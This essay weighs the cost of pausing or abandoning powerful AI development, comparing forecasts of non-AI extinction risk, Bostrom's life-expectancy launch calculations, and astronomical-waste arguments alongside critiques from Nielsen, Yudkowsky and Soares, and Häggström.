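To turn a risk $P$ over $n$ years into a yearly hazard $h$, one asks what constant yearly risk would add up to the same total:

$$h = 1-(1-P)^{1/n}$$

*Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* applies this to the tournament with $n = 78$, for the years 2023 to 2100. Excluding AI from the totals as well, as with Ord's figure above, leaves a risk by 2100 of about 0.6% for the superforecasters and about 3% for the experts. The yearly hazard is then roughly 1 in 12,500 for the superforecasters, 1 in 2,500 for the experts and 1 in 1,300 for Ord.

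These numbers are rough. Medians don't add up neatly, and the superforecasters' figures for nuclear weapons, pathogens and natural disasters total less than 0.1%, so the yearly hazard implied by their forecasts could be several times lower. Forecasts within the tournament also varied enormously. One forecaster in twenty gave a total extinction risk, including AI, equivalent to less than about 1 in 8 million a year.

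More basically, these people were all estimating the risk in the world they expected, where somebody might build powerful AI, rather than in a world without it. If Ord expected powerful AI to arrive by mid-century and suppress other dangers, the risk without it would be higher than his figures suggest, and if he expected it to help people make weapons, the risk would be lower. The superforecasters may come closest to describing a world without powerful AI, since they expected AI to advance slowly. But for the same reason, they probably gave little thought to what people could do with systems like those of 2026.

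### Is the danger growing?

The largest risks on Ord's list come from technologies that are still developing, so a constant hazard is a simplifying assumption. Bostrom expects the risk from causes other than AI to increase as such technologies appear. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* argues that synthetic biology could be worse than nuclear weapons because it might eventually let almost anyone cause an existential catastrophe, whereas only a few governments have been able to build nuclear weapons.

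Some writers call the present a "time of perils", in which humanity has become able to destroy itself but hasn't yet learned to prevent it. Bostrom cites a 2020 model by Leopold Aschenbrenner in which people can already make weapons that might end humanity but are still too poor to spend much on preventing this. In that model, faster growth can improve humanity's long-run chances, even if it raises the risk for a while, because it shortens the dangerous period. A halt that stopped progress in AI but not in biology could therefore prolong the time of perils.

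Less powerful AI could itself make this period more dangerous. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the chance that people would accidentally or deliberately cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The median expert put it at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if language models reached certain capabilities. One of these, according to *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, was matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Over ten years, those annual risks add up to about 3% and 14%.

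A world that stops just short of powerful AI may be more dangerous than one that never got so far, because people could misuse the AI they had without a much stronger AI to defend against it. Bostrom writes that near-powerful AI could lead to new bioweapons, swarms of autonomous drones, political breakdown and a major war, among other things, and warns that a pause would prolong the exposure. Safeguards may not help much if developers release their models openly, since others can retrain the models and nobody can recall them once thousands of people have copies. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) reports that the biologist Kevin Esvelt needed only a few hundred dollars to retrain an open model to be far more helpful to someone making pandemic agents.

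This is probably the best argument against treating a halt as safe, but it has limits. An epidemic with 100,000 deaths would be terrible but nowhere near extinction, and the forecasts don't show how much the extinction risk would rise. If the danger of a halt comes from near-powerful AI, that could also be a reason to halt sooner, before such AI exists.

Continuing to develop AI doesn't avoid the dangerous period either. Developers have to go through near-powerful AI to reach powerful AI, and they may do so very fast. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI able to replace human researchers could produce a century of technological progress in a decade. They imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast, so that the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that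 he and the others would probably have chosen a very different and riskier course if they had had to decide within 24 hours. Whether a long dangerous period at a fixed level of AI is worse than a short one at a rising level depends on whether people can build defences during a halt.

### Would powerful AI reduce the other risks?

Bostrom argues that an aligned superintelligence would make the world safer because it could predict the consequences of large decisions, help countries avoid war and counter new bioweapons. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) oppose racing to build such systems, but in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* they describe several ways AI could make war less likely. It could help countries monitor arms control agreements, make commitments they can't back out of and avoid the misjudgments that start wars. Economic growth might also leave countries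 with less to fight about. An aligned system could reduce natural risks too, by designing ways to deflect asteroids or helping people settle other planets, but Ord estimates these risks at only 1 in 10,000 per century, so there is little to gain from reducing them.

Nielsen thinks powerful AI would make things worse even if developers aligned it successfully. His concern is "recipes for ruin", cheap and easy technologies that could kill most or all of humanity. Whether any exist depends on nature, and Bostrom himself raised the possibility in an earlier paper as the "vulnerable world hypothesis". Nielsen gives mirror bacteria as a candidate. These would be engineered bacteria whose molecules are all mirror images of the normal ones, and some scientists think immune systems would fail to recognise them. Another candidate is a simple nuclear bomb. Ted Taylor, a leading American weapons designer,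 believed one could be built so simply that he refused to describe how.

Working on such things now takes a lot of expertise and money. A superintelligence would supply much of the expertise, and Nielsen expects that it could quickly discover what might otherwise have taken people centuries to find, or what they might never have found. Aligned systems might refuse to help, but Nielsen argues that militaries and open-source groups will want systems without restrictions. He also argues that deep understanding of nature is useful for both good and harm, as quantum mechanics led to both semiconductors and nuclear weapons. One unrestricted system and someone willing to use it would be enough. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, was trying to bring about the apocalypse, and by one historian's account police found it had enough sarin to kill over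 four million people. Its attacks killed dozens, but the cult lacked competence, which Nielsen worries superintelligence would provide.

Bostrom mostly imagines a world where whoever has superintelligence uses it to protect everyone, while Nielsen mostly imagines one where many people have it, including some who want to do harm. The protection Bostrom describes is most plausible if a few careful parties control the strongest systems, but those parties might use them to dominate everyone else. If access is wide, protection depends on whether defence is easier than attack. Nielsen gives reason to doubt that it is. Simple weapons can be very hard to stop, and no law of nature guarantees an affordable defence against every attack. A good defence may also require factories, vaccines and the cooperation of billions of people, while an attacker may need only one laboratory.

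Timing is a problem for Bostrom too. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that aligned superintelligence could solve some of the problems that rapid progress creates, but that others will arrive before it does. Rendall and colleagues make a similar point about war. If one country seems close to superintelligence, its rivals may fear that it will soon be able to destroy their nuclear deterrent by finding their submarines or shooting down all their missiles. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures would defeat such attempts. But governments might act on the fear whether or not it was justified, and they would do so before anyone had a superintelligence to keep the peace.

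Powerful AI therefore seems likely to reduce natural risks, but it is quite unclear whether it would reduce human-made ones. Bostrom's argument also applies only if the systems turn out to be aligned.

Many defences don't need powerful AI. Governments can control the equipment for synthesising DNA and require companies to screen orders for dangerous sequences. Police and intelligence agencies can watch the fairly small number of people who want to cause mass death. Control of fissile material is perhaps the main reason nobody has built a homemade nuclear bomb. Countries agreed in the Montreal Protocol to protect the ozone layer, and many of the scientists who had worked towards mirror life publicly gave it up and explained the danger in the journal *Science*.

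Nielsen calls this habit of dealing with problems as they arise the best reply to his argument. He thinks it will work in the short term but is harder to defend in the medium term, because it assumes that capabilities improve slowly enough for institutions to adapt. This weakness is serious if AI development races ahead, but much less so if AI is halted, since the halt gives institutions the time they need. But if biology eventually lets anyone cause mass death even without powerful AI, screening and treaties might not be enough, and people might have to choose between universal surveillance and a high risk of disaster.

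### Ten, a hundred and ten thousand years

The table shows the chance of extinction over three periods if each yearly hazard stayed constant. Ord's row again refers to existential catastrophe. The first row uses the likely upper limit on natural risk, and the others exclude risk from AI.

| Yearly hazard | 10 years | 100 years | 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural ceiling, 1 in 87,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 11% |
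| Superforecasters, 1 in 12,500 | 0.08% | 0.8% | 55% |
| Experts, 1 in 2,500 | 0.4% | 4% | 98% |
| Ord, 1 in 1,300 | 0.8% | 7% | over 99.9% |

Based on the forecasts, "hopefully safe" is a fair description of ten years without powerful AI, as far as extinction goes. Even on Ord's figures, the risk is below 1%, less than a tenth of the 13% at which waiting failed in the worked example. Near-powerful AI could raise the risk, and a smaller catastrophe is much more likely than extinction.

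A 4% or 7% chance of extinction or permanent collapse over a century is too high to call safe. But building powerful AI is still more dangerous than not building it on Ord's numbers, because the 10% risk from AI is larger than all the other risks combined. That would be true even if the AI immediately eliminated those other risks. The experts' figures for AI and for everything else are nearly equal. The superforecasters put the risk from AI at 0.38%, below their 0.6% for everything else, but their AI figure more than quadrupled when they assumed that AI at roughly human level or beyond would arrive by 2070.

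A constant hazard is not believable over ten thousand years, so the last column is useful mainly as a warning. Humanity would need an average hazard below about 1 in 95,000 a year to have a 90% chance of lasting that long. That is roughly an eighth of the superforecasters' figure and less than a seventieth of Ord's. People might reach that level without powerful AI, through treaties, better biosecurity and settlements beyond Earth. But they would have to keep every dangerous technology under control for the whole period, and they have done so with nuclear weapons for 81 years so far.

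## What does waiting cost people who are alive today?

Even on the experts' forecasts, the yearly risk of human extinction without powerful AI is only about 1 in 2,500. An individual's average risk of dying is much higher, at roughly 1 in 130 a year, because the 170,000 deaths a day add up to 62 million a year. Without powerful AI, humanity as a whole could therefore be fairly safe while everyone alive today still dies.

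Yudkowsky and Soares think everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence. Bostrom answers that one could equally say everyone will die if nobody builds it. Most people die of disease and ageing, and he bases his case against a long wait on these deaths. An aligned superintelligence might advance biology enough to cure the diseases and make old people young again. Bostrom imagines regrowing the neurons that Alzheimer's disease destroys, and cancer treatments that kill every tumour cell without the side effects of chemotherapy. If this is right, each year of delay could mean up to 62 million preventable deaths.

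The deaths caused by a delay would mostly come after the delay, not during it. If superintelligence arrived tomorrow and its cures took ten years to reach patients, they would come too late for people who die in the next ten years. Delaying superintelligence by one year would make the cures too late for people who die in the eleventh year as well. That is about as many people as would die during the delay, but most of the people dying today could not be saved even by an immediate launch.

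Extinction would kill about 8.2 billion people, as many as die in 130 years at the current rate. If we count only deaths among people alive today, a year's delay is worthwhile when it lowers the chance of extinction by more than about 0.8 percentage points. Bostrom separately models the question of timing, including whether safety research could keep reducing the risk by that much each year.

### Launching now or never

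Bostrom begins with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. Let $m_0$ be a person's yearly chance of dying without superintelligence, and $m_1$ the yearly chance after a successful launch. If this chance stays constant at $m$, a person lives another $1/m$ years on average, so someone with a 1 in 40 chance of dying each year can expect 40 more years. Let $q_0$ and $q_1$ be the quality of a year of life before and after the launch.

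Never launching is then worth $q_0/m_0$. Launching kills everyone at once with probability $x$ and is otherwise worth $q_1/m_1$, so it gives people more quality-adjusted life if

$$(1-x)\,\frac{q_1}{m_1} > \frac{q_0}{m_0}, \qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad x < 1-\frac{q_0\,m_1}{q_1\,m_0}.$$

Without superintelligence, Bostrom gives the average person 40 more years, because life expectancy at birth is about 73 worldwide and half of all people are younger than their early thirties. For life after a successful launch, Bostrom uses the death rate of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries, which is 0.05% to 0.08% a year. If medicine could hold everyone at about 0.07%, they would live another 1,400 years on average. With no change in quality of life, the limit on $x$ is

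$$1-\frac{40}{1400} \approx 97\%.$$

So launching raises life expectancy even if it has a 96% chance of killing everyone, because a 4% chance of living 1,400 years averages out to 56 years, compared with 40 years without launching.

If ageing instead proves incurable and superintelligence adds only 20 years, the limit is $1 - 40/60$, or 33%. The table gives Bostrom's results for these two cases and the results of the same formula for gains of 5 and 40 years.

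| Years left after a successful launch | Same quality of life | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 11% | 56% | 91% |
| 60 | 33% | 67% | 93% |
| 80 | 50% | 75% | 95% |
| 1,400 | 97% | 99% | 99.7% |

The exact length of a very long life hardly matters compared with whether superintelligence would stop ageing or only postpone death by a few years. IBTimes UK's *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans* (2026) gave a range of 1,200 to 1,400 years, which it described as theoretical. Even the lower figure gives a limit of 97%. Bostrom wrote in a reply to readers that he had picked 1,400 somewhat arbitrarily, to show that life expectancy can rise even when the risk is high.

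Quality of life matters a lot if the gain in years is small. But a study that Bostrom cites for another purpose suggests that better health alone would not double the value of a year. Among hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. To those patients, a year in excellent health was worth at most about 9% more than a year in their present condition. Superintelligence might improve life in many other ways, but anyone relying on the right-hand columns of the table has to specify them.

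The test also values a person's thousandth year as much as their next one. The 80-year row amounts to a coin flip between doubling one's remaining life and dying at once, which Bostrom grants few people would accept. He therefore counts additional years for less as a life gets longer, at a rate typical of studies in health economics. In the launch-or-never test, this lowers the limit only from 97% to 93%. At the same rate, people would accept a 40% chance of immediate death to double their remaining life, but most people are surely more cautious than that.

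Caring less about the distant future makes a much bigger difference. Bostrom's medium setting discounts future years by 3% a year, so a year of life a century from now counts for about a twentieth of a year today. Most of the 1,400 years then count for very little, and the limit falls from 97% to 44%. If superintelligence adds only 20 years, the limit falls from 33% to 15%. Even 15% is above the 10% chance of human extinction that Scher and colleagues attribute to many experts, but well below Irving's 50%.

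### How fast could medicine improve?

The launch-or-never test assumes that death rates fall as soon as the launch succeeds. But Bostrom doubts that systems just short of superintelligence would reduce deaths quickly, because new treatments have to go through long clinical trials and then take more time to reach patients around the world. A superintelligence would face at least some of the same delays.

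AI can find a promising molecule faster than people can, but doctors still have to watch patients for long enough to learn whether it helps them. For example, the company Insilico Medicine used AI to find a drug called rentosertib but still had to test it in patients, and it treats only one disease, a scarring of the lungs. A treatment for ageing could take much longer to test, unless researchers find early signs that reliably predict a longer life.

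Rentosertib is an imperfect guide to how quickly a superintelligence could deliver new treatments, since the AI behind it was far weaker. A superintelligence might design treatments so effective that small, short trials could prove they work. It might also predict side effects accurately, and regulators might let dying patients take drugs sooner. Nobody knows how much time these changes would save. Factories, hospitals and the speed at which patients' bodies respond would still limit the pace.

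A slow start does surprisingly little to the launch-or-never test. Suppose that cures arrive $d$ years after the launch and people keep dying at the old rate until then. The average person who survives the launch can expect

$$40\,(1-e^{-d/40}) + 1400\,e^{-d/40}$$

more years. With a lag of 20 years this comes to about 865, and the limit falls only from 97% to 95%. The people who live long enough to receive the cures gain so much that they make up for everyone who doesn't.

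Whether the cures work at all matters more. If superintelligence has a 10% chance of giving everyone 1,400 years and a 90% chance of leaving lifespans as they are, the limit is 77%. If the chance of success is 1%, the limit is 25%. So doubts about medicine must be very strong to defeat the argument, at least for people who value distant years fully.

The same arithmetic applies if the cures work perfectly but only some people get them. If a tenth of humanity receives them, a 77% risk is still justified in terms of average life expectancy, even though nine in ten people would face that risk without getting the cures. A reader of Bostrom's paper pointed out that if only billionaires benefited, the average would hardly change and the argument would fail. Bostrom leaves aside who would receive the benefits. This is a serious gap in an argument about the life expectancy of everyone alive, because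 people who don't expect to be treated have little reason to accept the danger.

### Medicine without powerful AI

Yudkowsky and Soares, in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, call "now or never" a false choice. They too would consider it a tragedy if humanity never created smarter-than-human minds, and Yudkowsky spent several years trying to bring about AI as quickly as possible before deciding that alignment would not happen automatically. But they point out that medical research continues without superintelligence. Researchers are only beginning to learn what gene therapy and cancer vaccines can do, and narrow AI, built for particular scientific tasks, can speed up the work without putting everyone in danger.

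Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that the sick and dying very likely have a better chance if humanity holds off on building superintelligence. This follows easily from their belief that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone. For someone who puts the risk at 10%, whether waiting gives the sick and dying a better chance depends on how much ordinary medicine can achieve.

Suppose, in the launch-or-never test, that ordinary research helped by narrow AI would take 30 years to produce the treatments that superintelligence could produce at once. With a constant 1 in 40 chance of dying each year, 47% of people would live to receive them. Average life expectancy without superintelligence would then be about 680 years rather than 40, and the limit would fall from 97% to 51%. A constant 1 in 40 chance implies about 200 million deaths a year, over three times the actual number, so more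 than 47% would probably survive, which would lower the limit further.

If ordinary medicine never cures ageing but adds a few years, the effect on the limit depends on how much longer superintelligence could let people live. If they could live 1,400 years with superintelligence, ten extra years without it would barely change the limit. But if superintelligence could add only 20 years, and ordinary medicine would have added ten of them anyway, the limit falls from 33% to 17%.

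Bostrom agrees that a breakthrough against ageing would be a reason to launch superintelligence later, and that it would matter as soon as people could see it coming. If people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, they could wait 50 years for superintelligence with about the same risk of death as waiting 9.5 years now. They would spend five years at the old risk and 45 years at a tenth of it, which is equivalent to 4.5 years at the old risk.

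A reader complained that Bostrom explores many rates of progress in AI safety but never estimates how likely a breakthrough against ageing is. Bostrom replied that progress against ageing has been slow so far, though AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. He sees this as another reason to hold any pause as late as possible, when stronger AI would be available for medical research. He gave no probability, and the complaint is fair. The result for a 30-year wait shows how much could depend on that probability.

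Yudkowsky and Soares also propose preserving people's brains after their hearts stop, until medicine can revive them and restore their health. They think an AI capable of offering immortality could almost certainly restore someone from a well-preserved brain. In their view, anyone who wants to live for centuries should sign up for preservation, which has better odds than a rogue superintelligence and puts nobody else at risk.

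Even modest odds of revival would change the result. If preservation had a one in four chance of giving people their 1,400 years, life expectancy without a launch would be 390 years, and the limit would fall to 72%. But the preserved brains would have to survive until there was a way to revive people. If revival requires powerful AI, preservation supports delaying it but not giving it up permanently.

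Bostrom thinks there is a reasonable chance that preservation methods have been good enough for decades. But almost nobody uses them, and he suspects that the thought of dropping out of their social lives and waking up in another age puts people off. Preservation can save few of the 170,000 people who die each day unless far more of them come to want it. This weakens the proposal as a policy for everyone, though not as advice to someone prepared to risk all human lives for a chance at immortality.

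### The old and the young

The same launch can be a good bet for one person and a terrible one for another. The table applies the launch-or-never test to people with 5, 40 and 70 years left to live, assuming their quality of life doesn't change.

| Years left without superintelligence | Launch gives 1,400 years | 1,400 years, discounted at 3% | Launch adds 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99.6% | 87% | 80% |
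| 40 | 97% | 44% | 33% |
| 70 | 95% | 31% | 22% |

If superintelligence would cure ageing and people valued distant years as much as near ones, the old and the young would mostly agree on whether to launch it. They would disagree sharply if the gain were smaller or they valued distant years less. For example, a launch that carried a 50% risk of death and otherwise added 20 years of life would be a good bet for someone with five years left but a bad one for a child.

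The old have less time to wait for a safer launch of powerful AI. Bostrom concludes that the old, the sick, the poor and the miserable should generally prefer an earlier launch than people who are comfortable and secure should. This assumes that treatments would arrive soon after the launch. If they took ten years, most people with five years left would face the risks of the launch but die before receiving any treatment.

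Prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off, usually favours an earlier launch. Suppose one person has five years left and another has 70, and a successful launch would give each of them 20 more. If their years count equally, launching is better when the risk is below 35%. If the first person's years count double, the limit rises to 43%.

Bostrom argues that people in poor countries have less reason to delay powerful AI because they have fewer years left to live on average. Life expectancy at birth differs by more than 25 years between the richest and poorest countries. Because poor countries have younger populations, the gap in average remaining years is smaller, but it doesn't close. However, poor people may be the last to receive new treatments. If so, giving their interests extra weight could favour waiting, since they would bear the full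 risk of a launch and get the benefits late.

It also isn't obvious that the old are worse off. They have little time left, but they have already had long lives. Bostrom asks readers to imagine a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 of a genetic condition, and a single dose of a drug that would let one of them live to 50. The 10-year-old doesn't seem to have a stronger claim just because he has lived less time. Bostrom finds it more plausible to compare their total lifespans, which are the same. In rich countries, that comparison on the whole still favours an earlier launch, because the young can expect decades of medical progress, so they tend to live longer in total than people now around 80.

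Others think that people need about 70 years for a full life and gain little from living longer. On this view, a launch offers less and endangers mainly the young, who haven't yet had their 70 years, so the best date would be much later. Bostrom answers that extra years seem unattractive because old age now brings illness, pain and loneliness, which superintelligence might remove. Most of the hospital patients would not give up even two months of a year of life in exchange for excellent health, which also suggests that many old people value staying alive more than the young imagine.

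But someone can want to live without being willing to gamble with everyone else's life. Yudkowsky and Soares note that, as far as they know, nobody has asked the sick and dying whether they want to put their families in severe danger for the chance of a cure.

### What life expectancy leaves out

In a footnote, Bostrom allows $x$ to stand for either the chance that a launch kills everyone or the expected share of humanity it would kill. A reader pointed out that, under the launch-or-never test, a 96% chance that everyone dies is therefore no worse than the certain death of 96% of humanity, provided the survivors live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would regard killing 96% of humanity to give the rest such long lives as monstrous. But those survivors could have children and carry on what people value, which nobody could do after extinction, so someone who cares even slightly about this should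 find the gamble on extinction even worse.

Bostrom replied that the test shows only that, if its assumptions hold, launching would raise life expectancy at any risk up to 97%, not that such a risk is "acceptable". He added that killing people by lottery may differ morally from letting technology advance, and that some people object to very unequal outcomes even when everyone had the same chance. The test leaves out both of these reasons for treating the two cases differently.

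A WIRED interviewer raised the same difference in *Nick Bostrom Has a Plan for Humanity’s ‘Big Retirement’* (2026). If AI kills everyone, no more people will be born, whereas people who die in the ordinary way leave others behind. Bostrom set this objection aside rather than answering it, saying that the issue had obviously concerned him a great deal but that the paper was about a different question, what would be best for people who exist now.

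Another reader suggested a way to separate extinction from early death. Suppose everyone became infertile but otherwise lived out a happy life. Nobody would die early, so life expectancy would stay the same, but the reader was confident that almost any politician would call it a catastrophe. Bostrom answered that governments act more as if they served living citizens than as if they gave equal weight to everyone who might ever live. They spend much less on the distant future than on the present population, and leave large debts to those who come later. That seems true, but people who care less about future generations than about themselves can still care a lot about whether there are any.

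Häggström suspects that Bostrom's restriction to existing people works as "a kind of deniability clause". Readers may take the paper as advice to hurry, but if anyone objects, Bostrom can say he was only working out what one ethical view implies. Häggström wants Bostrom to take responsibility for publishing this analysis before one that counts future generations. Häggström also dreads what policymakers might do with the paper.

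Bostrom did not reply directly to Häggström in the discussion of the paper, but he did answer readers who made similar complaints. He would not say that the view he had analysed was correct, or that he accepted it all things considered. He thinks it might deserve some votes in a "moral parliament", in which several ethical theories share the decision, and that it helps to study ethical theories one at a time. He also warns in the paper that it supports no particular policy, since nobody fully controls when superintelligence arrives, and attempts to change the date could backfire. The abstract says that the analysis takes a person-affecting view, but it opens with the comparison to risky surgery without that condition, and readers may remember the comparison better than the caveats.

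People's concern for their families also complicates the calculation. An old woman might gain from an early launch but prefer a later one for her grandchildren's sake. Bostrom accepts this, but points out that her grandchildren may want an earlier launch for her sake, so the two effects could roughly cancel out. This may be right about when to launch, as long as everyone concerned is already alive. But people who have not been born can't care about anyone in return, so nothing offsets the concern that living people have for them.

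Even a little concern for future generations can greatly lengthen the time someone would choose to wait before launching powerful AI. A reader tested this by reprogramming Bostrom's timing model for a case where the initial risk is 20% and safety research reduces it by a tenth each year. A person who cared only about living as long as possible would wait eight months. Someone willing to give up a tenth of that life expectancy for future generations would wait eleven years.

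## What does waiting cost the long-term future?

Someone who counted future generations as fully as people alive today could wait much longer than eleven years. Bostrom argued this himself in his 2003 article *Astronomical Waste*, which uses the simplest form of the impersonal view, total utilitarianism. This view adds up the well-being in every life an outcome contains. By that measure, a delay loses an enormous number of lives, but they are a tiny share of all the lives the future could contain.

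### The astronomical waste argument

Stars are burning now, and nobody is using most of their energy. A civilisation that had spread through space could use it to support people, so every year before humanity gets there means fewer people get to live. Bostrom estimated the loss for the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes our own and has about $10^{13}$ stars. If each star supported ten billion people, a century's delay would mean about $10^{23}$ fewer lives. If computers powered by the stars ran human minds as software, each star might support $10^{25}$ of them, and the same delay would mean $10^{38}$ fewer lives.

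A utilitarian who considered only the lives lost to delay would want technology to advance as fast as possible. But a delay loses only the lives that people would have lived in the meantime, while extinction also loses all later lives, and galaxies last for billions of years. Bostrom calculated that lowering existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years. He concluded that utilitarians can simplify the goal of maximizing expected aggregate utility to minimizing existential risk.

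This exchange rate doesn't depend on the huge numbers. Someone who finds $10^{38}$ absurd can use $10^{23}$ and get the same answer, because changing the number of people per star changes the loss from delay and the loss from extinction by the same factor. Doubts about whether humanity will ever settle other stars don't change the rate either, as long as most of the future's value would be out there. In the title of Bostrom's paper, "astronomical waste" refers to what delay loses, but many people now use the phrase for what extinction would lose, as the EA Forum's entry *Astronomical waste* points out.

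There is another way to measure the cost of delay. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, worked out how fast galaxies are moving out of reach. Because the expansion of the universe is accelerating, a signal that leaves Earth today at the speed of light can only ever reach galaxies that are now within 16.5 billion light years. That limit shrinks by about one light year every year. The volume of a sphere depends on the cube of its radius, so the share lost each year is roughly

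$$3 \times \frac{1}{16.5\ \text{billion}} \approx \frac{1}{5.5\ \text{billion}},$$

or about one part in 5 billion, as Ord puts it. This is about three galaxies a year, out of some 20 billion. Losing 1% takes about 50 million years, and losing 20% takes a billion. Ord had already argued in *The Precipice* that such a small relative loss doesn't justify "a grand strategy of haste". If waiting a year improved humanity's chance of success by even one part in 5 billion, the year would pay for itself.

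On this measure, reducing existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of about 50 million years, which is consistent with Bostrom's "over 10 million". The figure depends on the leading model of the universe, and Ord warns that some evidence casts doubt on that model. If the universe's expansion did not keep accelerating, these limits on how much of it we can reach might not apply.

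### What could go wrong during the wait

Both exchange rates include the resources lost to delay but leave out a much more important factor, the chance that humanity goes extinct from something else while it waits. A ten-year delay puts about one galaxy in 500 million out of reach. By the superforecasters' estimates, the chance of extinction from causes other than AI over those ten years is 0.08%, which is 400,000 times as large.

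Suppose that a successful launch of powerful AI would end all other dangers at once. A delay is then worthwhile only if it lowers the risk from AI by more than the background hazard adds in the meantime. The table shows the longest delay that a one-percentage-point reduction in AI risk would justify, using the yearly hazards given earlier.

| Yearly hazard during the wait | Delay worth one percentage point |
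|---|---|
| None, counting only lost galaxies | 50 million years |
| Natural ceiling, 1 in 87,000 | 870 years |
| Superforecasters, 1 in 12,500 | 125 years |
| Experts, 1 in 2,500 | 25 years |
| Ord, 1 in 1,300 | 13 years |

If powerful AI removed only half of the other dangers, these delays would double. If it removed none, the background hazard would be the same with or without AI, and the exchange rate would return to millions of years. Nobody knows which of these cases is closest to the truth, as the discussion of recipes for ruin showed.

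So the astronomical waste argument easily supports a ten-year pause that lowers the risk from AI by one percentage point, but it doesn't support waiting for millions of years while other dangers remain. Even at the highest hazard in the table, a year's delay is justified on the impersonal view if it lowers the risk of extinction by about 0.08 percentage points, compared with about 0.8 if we count only deaths among people alive today.

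### Never building it

Delaying powerful AI by a million years loses 0.02% of the reachable galaxies, but if humanity never builds it, we lose everything we could have achieved only with its help.

If relinquishing powerful AI forfeits most of what humanity could have achieved, relinquishment is itself an existential catastrophe. Bostrom's definition includes the "permanent and drastic destruction" of humanity's potential, and he later listed permanent stagnation as one example. Humanity would survive but never reach technological maturity, the point at which it has nearly as much productivity and control over nature as is feasible. Ord's definition also covers dystopias from which humanity can never recover, including some that people might choose. One of his examples is a worldwide renunciation of technological progress, because natural disasters would eventually kill everyone.

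In 2025 some people concerned with the long-term future used this reasoning to argue that they should also fear AI *not* being developed. They compared two futures. In one, misaligned AI destroys humanity this century, and the future is worth nothing. In the other, humanity never builds advanced AI because it fears that outcome. People live on Earth for another 100,000 years, about as well as they do now, until a supervolcano or an asteroid kills them. This second future might achieve a billionth of humanity's potential. Compared with a future that achieves half of that potential, both are almost total losses.

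Let $v$ be the value of humanity's future without powerful AI, as a share of its value if powerful AI goes well, and let $x$ be the chance that building it causes a catastrophe worth nothing. If the only options are to build now or never, building is better when

$$1 - x > v.$$

If $v$ is a billionth, building is better even when it has a 99% chance of destroying everything. If $v$ is a half, building is better only when the risk is below 50%. Someone who puts the risk at 20% should give up powerful AI permanently only if a future without it would be more than 80% as valuable as one where it is built safely.

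People often cite the long-term future as a reason for caution about AI. It can be a good reason to pause, but it is also a strong reason not to let the pause become permanent. Suppose a pause would cut the risk from AI from 20% to 10%, and there were no other dangers. If a future without powerful AI is worth almost nothing, the pause is a mistake when its chance of becoming permanent is above about 11%. If such a future is worth half as much as success, that threshold is 25%.

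How bad stagnation is also depends on what people value. *Existential Risk Is Badly Named* points out that most ethical views would prioritize preventing extinction, but that the importance of preventing stagnation depends on what one counts as desirable development and how desirable one thinks it is. If eight billion people lived on Earth at any time, each for 80 years, the stagnant future would contain about ten trillion lives. A total utilitarian would consider this next to nothing compared with the number of lives possible if humanity settled other star systems, while someone who thinks humanity has no duty to fill the universe could call it a long and successful history.

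### Is a great future out of reach without powerful AI?

Those who think waiting would harm the long-term future argue that some scientific projects would take people millennia without AI, that people can't coordinate well enough to deal with existential risks other than AI, and that settling space requires machines that can operate on their own far from Earth.

The point about millennia is weak on its own, because taking 5,000 years longer to reach the stars would lose humanity only one galaxy in a million. Slow progress is a serious problem only because something might destroy humanity along the way. If the risk stayed constant at the superforecasters' estimate, humanity would have a 67% chance of surviving those 5,000 years. The chance would be about 14% at the experts' estimate and 94% at the upper limit for natural risk. So the question is mostly whether people can reduce human-made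 risks without powerful AI and keep them low.

Supervolcanoes and asteroids are therefore odd examples of what would end the stagnant future. NASA changed the orbit of a small asteroid in 2022 by crashing a spacecraft into it, and people would have 100,000 years to improve on that. Engineered pandemics are a much better example of a danger that people might never get under control.

Settling space would certainly require a lot of automation. Ord expects that spacecraft travelling between groups of galaxies would have to last for millions of years, and that such journeys would be particularly difficult for flesh-and-blood humans. But a probe that can repair itself and build a settlement doesn't have to outperform the best human experts at nearly all intellectual work. The 2025 argument was for "advanced AI", defined as any system that can plan, act on its own and understand its strategic position,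 which is a much lower bar than powerful AI. Humanity could give up powerful AI and keep many weaker systems, so the argument works better against a ban on nearly all AI than against giving up powerful AI alone.

Some of the people who most fear building AI soon also think that never building it would be terrible. By one such AI safety researcher's admittedly rough estimates, if humans kept control of their part of the universe without superintelligence, they would have about an 80% chance of eventually doing at least as well as filling it with flourishing human civilisations. The researcher expected them to do many of the things a superintelligence would have done, "the long way", provided that people could always leave a failing society and start another elsewhere. But the researcher also estimated an 80% chance that a more intelligent alien species, or an AI built by one, would overpower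 humanity first. Together, these estimates give humans only about a 16% chance of achieving such a future themselves.

The fear of aliens comes from humans having appeared fairly early in the history of the universe. If expansionist aliens are common, they will eventually take all the free space, after which no new species can evolve. This would explain why we are early, but many other things might too, and the researcher expected the nearest aliens to be over 100 million light years away. The fear therefore seems a poor basis for policy in this century.

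The politics of a permanent ban are a better reason for pessimism. To keep powerful AI unbuilt forever, someone would have to be able to stop everyone else from building it, in every country and eventually on every planet. If that authority collapsed, the ban would only have been a delay. If it lasted, it might also stop people from leaving to try other ways of living, and the optimistic odds depend on people being able to do that. Enforcing the ban could then make the future bad, even if people could have managed well without powerful AI.

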